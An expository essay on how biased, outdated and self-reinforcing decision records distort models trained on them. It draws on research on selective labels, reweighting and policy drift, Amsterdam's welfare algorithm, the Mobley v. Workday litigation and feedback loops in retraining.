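In practice, the office's records don't show which applications were equally good. Suppose 1,000 people from each group applied, and the officers funded 400 from group A and 300 from group B. Call an applicant qualified if they would get a grant under the endorsed standard, and assume for simplicity that the officers funded only qualified people. Two very different explanations fit these figures.

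| | Group A | Group B, if the officers discriminated | Group B, if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 500 | 375 |
| Granted | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of qualified applicants granted | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Qualified but refused | 100 | 200 | 75 |

If the officers discriminated, software should grant 100 more applications from group B to treat the groups alike. If they did not, the same change would fund at least 25 people who don't qualify. A council might still want to know why fewer members of group B qualify, since builders may overcharge them or banks may refuse them loans, but the officers' decisions would not need correcting.

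The record contains only the 400 and the 300, so it can't show which explanation is right. A longer record couldn't either. Extra columns help only if the officers filled them in fairly. If they were more willing to write "inflated estimate" on a file from group B, an analyst who compared files with the same remarks would find equal treatment.

The office could learn more by having reviewers reread a random sample of refused applications with names and addresses removed. Of 100 refused applicants from group B, about 29 should be qualified if the officers discriminated (200 of 700), but only about 11 if they did not (75 of 700). The figure for group A should be about 17. The reviewers would have to apply the endorsed standard, because reviewers with the same habits as the officers would find little to correct.

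Even comparing 400 with 300 requires knowing who belongs to which group. The university application form of the 1980s did not record race, so nobody could say what share of minority applicants any medical school accepted. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about race, and the editorial called it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them.

### Training on decisions and training on outcomes

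Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that the direction of bias in a model trained on a biased record depends on the label it is trained to predict. A model trained to predict the past decisions inherits their bias, but one trained on the outcomes of the people the deciders selected can reverse it.

Suppose the office has 300 applications from each group that look identical on paper. The officers know things about the builders that the files omit, and can tell that a third of the repairs have a 50% chance of lasting, a third have a 70% chance, and a third have a 90% chance. They grant an application from group A if the chance is at least 60%, but require at least 80% for group B. The model's inputs are the file and the applicant's group, and it learns one of the following, depending on the label.

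| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the officers granted the application | 67% | 33% |
| Whether they granted it and the repair lasted, counting refusals as failures | 53% | 30% |
| Whether the repair lasted, among granted applications only | 80% | 90% |
| True chance of lasting, all applications | 70% | 70% |

The last kind of training favours group B because the officers let through only its best repairs. The harsher they are to group B, the better its successful applicants look. Both predictions are above the true 70%, and the error is larger for group B. Rambachan and Roth likewise say that as the deciders' bias against a group grows, the predictions become less accurate for that group but more favourable to it.

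Their result holds only when the record has outcomes only for people the deciders selected (selective labels), the deciders hold one group to a stricter standard, and they use relevant information that the record lacks. If they used no such information, the selected applicants would be typical of others with the same files, and the stricter standard wouldn't distort the predictions. The outcomes must also be free of label bias, a systematic error in recorded decisions or outcomes that differs between groups. If inspectors fail sound repairs more often in group B's houses, a model trained on their reports will learn that error.

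The kind of discrimination also matters. In the example, the officers assessed group B's builders carefully but held them to too high a standard. If the officers had instead approved group B's applications at random, without assessing the builders, only 70% of the approved repairs would have lasted, and the model would have rated group B below group A's 80%. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or noisier judgments about one group, could lead to different conclusions from theirs.

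They illustrated the theory with records of more than 350,000 police searches under New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the hidden information and removed searches from the data to imitate police forces with different amounts of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on whether searches had found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained on whether the police had searched someone, or on searches and finds combined, placed more of them there. The simulated police chose whom to search by a threshold on predicted risk, as the theory assumes. The results therefore show that the effect can be sizeable when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

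Real records may be less clear-cut. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the standard model learned from interview outcomes, yet it chose a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Its label was whether an applicant got the job, which depended partly on the interviewers' decisions, so their bias could have entered the label.

Proxies also work differently when a model learns from outcomes. If other fields reveal the group, the model will reverse the bias with or without the group column. If they reveal it only partly, the bias may persist or reverse. If deciders had given a group easier access, the model could disadvantage that group, because its selected members would include more weak cases.

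An institution that has no outcome data can only train a model on its decisions, such as the American Arbitration Association's awards. The familiar warning about biased records is correct in that case.

### Corrections and what they assume

Engineers can try to remove a known bias by changing the data or the training. Reweighting makes some cases count more than others. In a common version, each case gets the weight

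(size of its group × number of cases with its decision) ÷ (all cases × number in its group with its decision).

For the record of 400 and 300 grants, this gives:

| | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.875 | 1.083 |
| Group B | 1.167 | 0.929 |

After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 350 grants in 1,000 applications, so the model no longer learns from the totals that group B has a lower grant rate. Weighting this way assumes that the two groups should have the same grant rate, which is right if both groups have 500 qualified people but wrong if group B has only 375.

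Label-bias correction instead estimates what the decisions would have been without the bias. If a qualified member of group B had a 60% chance of getting a grant and a qualified member of group A had an 80% chance, the record contains only three-quarters of the grants that group B should have received. Dividing the model's predictions for group B by 0.75 raises their average from 30% to 40%. But this requires knowing the 0.75 ratio, and the ratio has to be the same for every kind of application. If the officers discriminated only on applications for wheelchair ramps, dividing every prediction by 0.75 would raise the predictions too much for roofs and too little for ramps.

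Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, calculate suitable weights without knowing how biased the past decisions were. They assume that the decision-makers meant to be accurate and departed from the right decisions only as far as their bias required. The engineer must also choose a measure of fairness that the right decisions would satisfy, such as equal grant rates, so the disputed assumption lies in that choice.

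Fairness constraints leave the data alone and restrict the model. Training minimises the usual loss, but only among models for which some difference between groups stays below a limit:

minimise loss(*θ*), subject to |rate<sub>A</sub> − rate<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *ε*.

The rate can be the share of each group that gets a grant, which again assumes that equal shares are right. It can also be a rate of error, such as the share of qualified people whom the software refuses. This allows the groups to differ in how many people qualify, but it requires a list of who is qualified. If that list comes from the recorded decisions, a perfect copy of a biased panel, such as the one at St George's, makes no errors in either group and so satisfies the constraint.

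### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers there read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted software to take over the first sorting, so that fewer people would be investigated and more of those investigated would have made errors.

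Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The labels were a weak point. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that judging whether a case was worth investigating had been partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

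In the first tests in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few institutions do before introducing software, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

Rambachan and Roth's theory may explain this pattern. If caseworkers referred Dutch people and women for investigation on weaker grounds than others, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would then rate Dutch people and women as low-risk and flag everyone else more often. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the subjective labels could have produced the pattern in some other way.

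Whether the first model was biased against people without Dutch nationality also depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for it:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
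| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. On the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation worthy". When groups differ like this, no imperfect model can make every such measure equal. As with the 400 and 300 grants, we can't tell from these figures whether the groups really differed or whether caseworkers and investigators had judged them differently.

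The city wanted groups to bear the burden of needless investigations equally, so it decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group. The engineers then reweighted the training data. Among people labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among the rest, they did the reverse. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

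In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Accounts differ on the pilot's exact months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 of its own money and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

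Lighthouse Reports suggests that the engineers set the threshold for flagging too low, which is easy to do when half of the training cases are suspicious but very few real cases are. This would explain the additional investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. The weights had balanced the groups in one set of old cases, but that did not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 13 even with an unbiased model. These rates are invented, but they show how hard it is to test fairness on 1,600 cases.

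The correction targeted only nationality, and it also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the groups overall would not guarantee fairness to people who belong to several of them, such as migrant women.

The people who might have endorsed or rejected the standard had little say in it. A committee of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. City council members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it. After the shutdown, the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for the retired model, still describes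 the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Bias from outside the institution's record

An institution that builds on a general language model may also import bias from the model's training text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave such models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate.

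The recommendations also correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, although nobody had trained the models on those lenders' records. So the grants office's model could be biased before the office trains it on any of its own files.

Telling the models to use no bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This remedy is easy to apply and probably worth trying, but the applications stated the applicant's race outright, which made race easy for a model to ignore. The instruction may be less effective against bias that comes through surnames and districts. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

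### Discrimination law at the end of 2026

US law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their group and using a seemingly neutral practice that harms one group more than others. The second is called disparate impact, and people can sue over it without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. This matters for models trained on records because their developers rarely intend the harm.

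The most closely watched US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its software and got none. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so reproduce their biases. They also point to possible proxies, such as the mention of Morehouse College, a historically Black college, on Mobley's CV, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Another plaintiff argues that gaps in employment could reveal an illness. Workday denies that its tools discriminate or that they learn in this way, and says employers make the decisions.

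The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. To win, they must show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and prove that the practice caused it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed as well. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, notes that under this ruling a software company that screens applicants for employers can itself be liable for discrimination.

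The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring wider class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to split up the age group. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

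That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the software was biased. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so more than nine in ten applications did not lead to an offer. A better test would compare rejection rates by age with the features on and off, but Workday says the data it handed over do not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

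Federal agencies have meanwhile withdrawn from this area. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, has removed or narrowed three long-standing protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the change on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the change.

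Some states and cities have moved the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, though a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. These bias audits compare how often a tool selects each group, so they can reveal a gap like 400 against 300, but not its cause.

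The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The law requires developers of such software to examine their training data for bias. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct that bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Older European equality laws prohibit indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

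## Outdated priorities, drift and self-reinforcing records

A fair and complete record can still mislead a model, because the institution may have changed its standard during the years the record covers. A model trained on all of the grants office's files at once learns a blend of what the officers did fifteen years ago and what they do now. Once the model is in use, its own decisions also enter the record and can hold back later changes to the standard.

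### Three kinds of change

An institution can adopt new priorities openly. Suppose that twelve years into the invented office's fifteen-year record, the council votes to stop paying for gas boilers to cut emissions. Officers used to grant 70% of these applications and now refuse them all. If the same number arrives every year, the grant rate over the whole record is 70% × 12/15, or 56%. Software that predicts from this overall rate, and grants any application with a predicted chance above one half, would still approve gas boilers three years after the council stopped funding them. An analyst could detect the change from the decisions, but the council's minutes already give its date and the reason for it.

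Practice can also change without any announcement. This is called policy drift. The officers pay half to owners less than ten per cent over the income limit. Perhaps in the early years they did so only for owners up to three per cent over, and each new officer copied the habit and stretched it a little. An analyst could find this only in the decisions, because it isn't written down anywhere else. But other events can change the decisions in similar ways. If a strict officer retired, the average decision would shift even though nobody had changed their mind. If the roofs got worse, officers would grant more applications under the same standard. An analyst can check for a retirement if the record names who made each decision, and for worsening roofs if the files describe their condition well.

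Political scientists usually mean something else by policy drift. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less fully as society changed. Galvin and Hacker, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define drift as a change in a policy's results caused by a failure to update its rules when social and economic conditions change. They say it has become more common as polarisation and gridlock make it harder to pass new laws.

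The office's $40,000 income limit could drift in this sense. Suppose the council set it fifteen years ago, and prices and wages have both risen by 3% a year since. An owner who earned $30,000 then earns about $46,700 now, which buys no more than before but is well over the limit. This change barely shows in the record. Officers treat a recorded income of $46,700 as they would have fifteen years ago, so a model that copies them will do equally well on old and new cases. Most of the people newly excluded never apply. Detecting the change requires outside information, such as a price index or the number of city households under the limit.

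The last two kinds of change can offset each other. Officers who widened their margin may have been making up for inflation that the council had ignored, keeping the results closer to what the council first intended. Or they may have become careless with public money. The trend in the decisions looks the same either way, so the council should see it before anyone builds the most recent practice into software.

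### Inferring changing priorities from decisions

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits one reward function to the whole record. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, instead infer how a decision-maker's priorities changed from one decision to the next. In a contextual bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options, each with facts that help predict its value, and learns from experience. The paper's main example is liver transplants. Each time a donated liver becomes available, doctors choose a patient from the waiting list, and over the years they learn which facts about patients and organs matter.

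The model of the decider has four steps:

1. At time *t*, the decider has beliefs about how much each fact matters. A bell curve of possible weights, centred on *β*<sub>t</sub>, represents these beliefs.
2. The decider draws one set of weights from this curve and gives each patient a score, the weighted sum of the facts.
3. The decider picks a patient with a probability proportional to exp(*α* × score). This is the same formula as in maximum-entropy IRL, and *α* sets how closely choices follow scores.
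4. The decider sees how the choice turned out and adjusts the beliefs, which gives *β*<sub>t+1</sub>.

The analyst has only the facts and the choices, not the doctors' beliefs or their impressions of how each case went. Hüyük and colleagues offer two ways to infer these. One assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and also estimates the weights the decision-maker was learning towards.

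The other, which they used on the real transplant records, assumes only that beliefs rarely change abruptly. It treats the change between one decision and the next as a random step, with large steps much less likely than small ones. A computer starts with a guess at the weights behind each decision and draws a plausible path of beliefs through them. Given that path, it proposes new weights for each decision and tends to keep those that make the recorded choice more probable. It repeats these two steps many times, and the resulting paths show the likely course of the beliefs and how uncertain it is.

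A simpler approach is to divide the record into periods and run ordinary IRL on each. Hüyük and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated deciders whose beliefs they knew, with 500 decisions each. Dividing the record into five periods gave average errors of 0.29 to 0.37, and ten periods did worse. Treating the whole record as one period gave errors of 0.15 to 0.26, even though six of the seven deciders had changed their beliefs. The divided records did worse because each period contained too few cases. The method that assumes gradual change had errors of 0.13 to 0.20. So a small office that fits a new model to each year's files may learn less about its current standard than if it ignored the dates.

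The researchers drew 2,500 donations from US liver transplant records covering 1995 to 2020. For each one, they compared the recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time on eight facts. Two of these were blood tests: INR, which measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine, which reflects how well the kidneys work. In 2000, these two tests were the least important of the eight facts. Their importance rose sharply during the following decade, fell towards its end, and rose again from 2015.

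These turns match known events. In 2002 the transplant system introduced the MELD score, a measure of how ill a patient is, which gives INR and creatinine the most weight. Later, more patients with conditions that the score misses, such as liver cancer, received exception points that moved them up the list. In 2015 the system capped these points. The method was not given any of these dates, so the match is good evidence that it can detect real changes.

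Creatinine's fall in importance does not necessarily mean that doctors trusted it less. They were giving livers to patients with exception points, which the analysis did not include, so a missing variable looked like a change of priorities. The published figures are also shares of a total, so one variable's importance can fall merely because another's rises.

The MELD score has a third component, bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. Its importance didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest this is because bilirubin counts for less in the score and patients were sicker in later years. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were offered after the result was known. The researchers themselves advise analysts to decide beforehand which changes to look for and when, and call it invalid to run the method and then explain whatever trends appear. They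 also don't claim to recover anyone's real intentions. A doctor who learned from experience that creatinine matters would make the same choices as one who was following new instructions.

In the grants office, officers would choose whether to grant or refuse. Suppose the weight on tax arrears moved from −2 to −1 over fifteen years while the weight on high need stayed at 2. The council would learn that its officers now gave arrears half as much weight relative to need. If both weights had halved, the officers might only have become less consistent.

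### What old cases cost in accuracy

War has twice disrupted Ukraine's courts, which makes their decisions a severe test of models trained on old data. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) divides about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Language models predicted from the facts of each case whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on all three. The table gives the larger general-purpose model's scores out of 100, with the three outcomes weighted equally. Guessing would score about 33.

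| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

In the last column, which covers cases from 2022 onwards, a model trained on the oldest decisions scored 18 points lower than one trained on decisions from the same years, and was not far above guessing. This gap is a fairer measure of the effect of old data than the fall from 68.2 to 41.0 in the top row, which Ovcharov emphasises. That fall overstates the effect because every model scored lowest on the wartime cases.

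New kinds of dispute and new wording would also lower the scores, so the loss doesn't show that judges had changed their minds about the same facts. Martial law created new grounds for dismissing a claim, and a smaller model's predictions worsened most for dismissals. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but the study left out criminal cases. Whatever the cause, a court that used the old model would get poor predictions.

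Models trained on recent decisions did much better on old cases than models trained on old decisions did on recent ones. The model trained on wartime decisions predicted pre-war cases as well as the model trained on pre-war decisions did. Ovcharov's explanation is that new statutes mostly add to the old ones without replacing them, so recent decisions still deal with older law, whereas no decision from 2010 could deal with a law from 2022.

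The order of training also mattered. When Ovcharov trained the same model on the three periods from oldest to newest, its score on the wartime cases rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and its score on the pre-war cases did not fall. In the reverse order, its score on the wartime cases fell from 62.1 to 49.9. These figures, which come from only one or two runs each, suggest that an institution can keep its old cases in training if the newest come last. The gain may be small, though, because the model scored 59.1 when trained on wartime cases alone.

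In their study of academic journals, Gong and colleagues ran a similar test that didn't involve a war. They trained one of their models on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It put 46.7% of them in the right tier, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. It also predicted the top tier roughly 45 times, though the test contained only 30 top-tier articles. The researchers think leading journals have become more selective as submissions have grown, so an idea good enough for the top tier in 2017 might not be good enough now.

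The gap is 14 articles out of 120, and part of it may be due to the older training set being a quarter smaller (3,368 articles against 4,479). The model trained on the older set still did much better than guessing. Gong and colleagues conclude that the cutoff had moved while the signs of a good idea had stayed much the same, and they recommend regular retraining. If they are right about the cutoff, a simpler fix might be enough for some institutions. The grants office could use all fifteen years of records to learn how officers rank applications, and only the latest year to set the cutoff.

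### How far back to train

Old cases are out of date, but discarding them leaves fewer to learn from. A simple model shows how many years of cases to use. Suppose the office wants to estimate the current chance of a grant for one kind of application. The chance moves by *δ* a year, *n* applications arrive each year, and each decision has variance *σ*². For yes-or-no decisions, the variance is at most 0.25, when officers grant half the applications. The office estimates the chance by averaging the decisions from the last *L* years.

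The cases in this window are *L*/2 years old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current standard by *δL*/2. The window contains *nL* cases, so chance adds a variance of *σ*²/(*nL*). The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

*δ*²*L*²/4 + *σ*²/(*nL*).

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, *δ*²*L*/2 − *σ*²/(*nL*²), equals zero, which gives

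*L*³ = 2*σ*²/(*nδ*²).

With *σ*² = 0.25 and 200 applications a year, the best window is about 1.8 years if the standard moves by 2 percentage points a year (*δ* = 0.02) and about 4.6 years if it moves by half a point a year (*δ* = 0.005). The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error).

| Years of cases used | Typical error, standard moving 2 points a year | Typical error, standard moving half a point a year |
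|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 15 | 15.0 points | 3.9 points |

Using somewhat too little history causes less error than using far too much. If the standard moves by 2 points a year, an office that trains on all the records it has kept will be off by 15 points, almost entirely because older records lag behind the current standard.

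The formula also implies that a busy office should use a shorter window than a quiet one. Eight times as many applications would halve the best window. Rare types of application need a longer window. The office has decided about forty applications for wheelchair ramps in fifteen years, or roughly three a year, so with *δ* = 0.02 the best window for ramps is about seven and a half years. Even then the typical error is 13 points, so the engineers can't learn much from the record about the current standard for ramps, whatever window they choose.

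If the movement is steady, the office can do better than any window by fitting a straight line through all fifteen years and using its value at the end. This removes the lag, and with 200 applications a year the typical error is about 1.8 points. But if the officers changed direction two years ago, the line will continue the old trend.

Nobody knows *δ* in advance, so engineers can train models on windows of different lengths, test them all on the most recent cases, and keep the length that does best. The test cases have to be later than the training cases. Ovcharov points out that the main collections of legal test cases for language models are split at random, so the training and test cases come from the same years and any loss from ageing is hidden. A model also keeps ageing in use. With *δ* = 0.02, two years without retraining add 4 points to the lag.

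All of these methods estimate what officers do now. If practice has moved in a direction the council would reject, a shorter window brings the model closer to the wrong standard.

### Dated changes and policy versions

The formula doesn't apply to the ban on gas boilers, because the standard changed all at once. Under the new policy, every boiler decision from before the vote is wrong and every later one is right, so engineers should discard the earlier ones. A two-year window would exclude good cases if the vote was three years ago and include bad ones if it was last year.

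A cut-off does more harm when the change is small. Suppose the office has 50 decisions since a minor change and thousands from before it. An estimate from the 50 alone has a typical error of 0.5/√50, or about 7 percentage points. If the change moved the grant rate by only 3 points, the old cases give a better estimate, although they are out of date. The cut-off should apply only to cases that the change affects. The vote on boilers made no difference to roofs, so discarding everything from before the vote would lose the office twelve years of useful roof decisions.

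To cut a record this precisely, engineers need to know which policy the officer applied in each case. The decision date may not show this. If an owner applied in June and the new policy began in July, the officer might still decide the case in August under the old rules, because they were in force when the owner applied. The office should therefore store the policy version with each case.

Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a fuller record of this type. It keeps the software's recommendation apart from the final decision, with the reason for any departure, the sources behind the decision, the responsible reviewer, the outcome, and the versions of the policy and the software. For the grants office, the additional part of a line might look like this:

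| Part of the line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version applied | Version 4, in force from 1 July |
| Software version | 2.1 |
| Software's recommendation | Refuse |
| Officer's decision | Half grant |
| Reason for departing | "Part of income was a one-off insurance payment" |
| Officer saw the recommendation before deciding | No |

The last row is an addition to Sarker's list, and it becomes important once a model retrains on the record. Sarker also wants rule-lookup software to exclude superseded rules before it searches for relevant ones. Otherwise an old rule that closely matches the wording of a case could rank above its replacement. The framework is a design that Sarker has tested only on simulated decisions.

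Keeping versions of a rule records explicit changes, but it doesn't help with an income limit that nobody has touched for fifteen years. Sarker proposes reviewing each rule at intervals that depend on how often it changes, how much it matters, how much else relies on it and how uncertain its meaning is. This formula could make the income limit's problem worse, because a rule that never changes gets a very long interval between reviews unless someone counts rising prices as a change that affects it. The council could more simply tie the limit to a price index or give it an expiry date.

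### How decisions feed back into the record

Software changes the record that later versions learn from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers on such effects and distinguished five loops by what the decision changes. The examples in the table are from the invented office.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
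|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies next time | Owners in a district with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real situation | A refused roof lets in water, and the ceiling rots |
| Feature | What the file shows about the person | The next application lists an earlier refusal |
| Outcome | The result that someone later records | Half a grant pays for a patch, and the roof leaks again |
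| ML model | Which outcomes become training data | Inspectors visit only the houses that got grants |

The outcome loop could have affected the widow in the office's sample line. Her roof repair failed, probably because she received only a half grant, but a model trained on outcomes might learn from the leak that such repairs are a poor use of money. In the machine-learning (ML) model loop, the problem of selective labels recurs each time the office retrains its model.

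People can also adapt to decisions on purpose. If builders notice that estimates just under $9,000 usually succeed, more of their estimates will fall just under that amount. The files the model receives will then change because of its own past decisions, not because of the houses.

These loops can worsen a bias or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where users left if the software did not recommend a certain item to them. The group that was less interested in the item shrank from 504 members to 89. In another simulation, the software at first underestimated one group's interest, but the error almost disappeared as the software kept collecting data on what people clicked. The second loop brought in accurate new information about users, whereas in the first, the software could no longer observe the users who left.

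### When a model retrains on its own decisions

A model that predicts decisions can create a more direct loop, because its own decisions can become its next labels. Suppose officers used to grant half of a certain kind of application, and a model learned this rate, 0.5. The officers then come to think that 0.7 would be right. By now the software decides 90% of applications, drawing lots at the rate it has learned, and officers decide the other 10%. Each time the office retrains the model on the latest entries, the new rate is

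0.9 × (old rate) + 0.1 × 0.7.

The first retraining moves the model from 0.5 to 0.52. After five it reaches only 0.58, and it takes seven to get halfway to 0.7. Shortening the training window, the usual remedy for drift, doesn't help because it removes the older entries, which people made, and leaves the newer ones, most of which the software made.

The result is worse if the software applies a cutoff instead of drawing lots. Suppose it grants every application whose chance of a grant exceeds one half. If officers would grant 60% of another kind of application, the software grants all of them, and the grant rate in the new entries is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60%, or 96%. If the officers later decide that only 30% deserve a grant, the recorded rate falls to 93%, and the software still grants everything. Even if officers refused every application that reached them, the rate would be 90%, so retraining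 the model will never make it reflect the officers' new priorities. For the rate to fall below one half when officers grant 30%, they would have to decide more than 71% of these applications themselves.

The 96% would also mislead people. Before the software arrived, the record showed that officers were divided about these applications. Afterwards it seems to show that they almost all agreed, so an engineer who trusts a model more where it is confident would send fewer of these cases to a person.

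One remedy is to leave the software's decisions out of the training data, which is possible only if the record marks them. The model then moves to about 0.7 at the next retraining. But if the office receives 200 such applications a year, officers decide only 20 of them, and an estimate from 20 cases has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Those 20 must also be typical, because if the office sends its officers only the difficult files, the model will apply the standard it learns from them to easy files.

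A better arrangement is to have officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the software's recommendations. A hundred a year would reduce the typical error to about 5 points. This gives up part of the saving in staff time, but without the sample the office would have little evidence of what its officers currently think.

### Lock-in and human review

The law professor Rebecca Crootof described a similar danger for courts in a 2019 essay, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*. In common-law countries, judges develop much of the law through their decisions. Crootof argues that turning rules and procedures into software gives them a new kind of permanence. Courts already change slowly, and she fears that combining judges with software would make the law stagnate and weaken the courts' legitimacy.

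Laqueur and Copus's review scheme avoids part of this problem, because judges still decide every case and new human decisions keep entering the record. But a high error score means only that a ruling departs from past practice. Suppose people with a certain kind of claim have won 10% of the time, and one judge becomes convinced that they should win. Her first favourable ruling scores 0.90 and goes to the top of the review list, alongside real mistakes. If reviewers treat the score as proof of error, they will undo the change as it begins. They could instead use the scores to notice the change early, since several high-scoring rulings in the same direction, with similar reasons, may be the start of a new standard.

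Having a person sign each decision does not necessarily break the loop either. At the American Arbitration Association, a human arbitrator revises and signs every draft. If the grants office did the same and its officers changed one draft in ten, every entry in the record would carry an officer's name, and nine in ten would match the software's recommendation. Someone reading the record could not tell whether the officers had agreed with those drafts or signed them without much thought.

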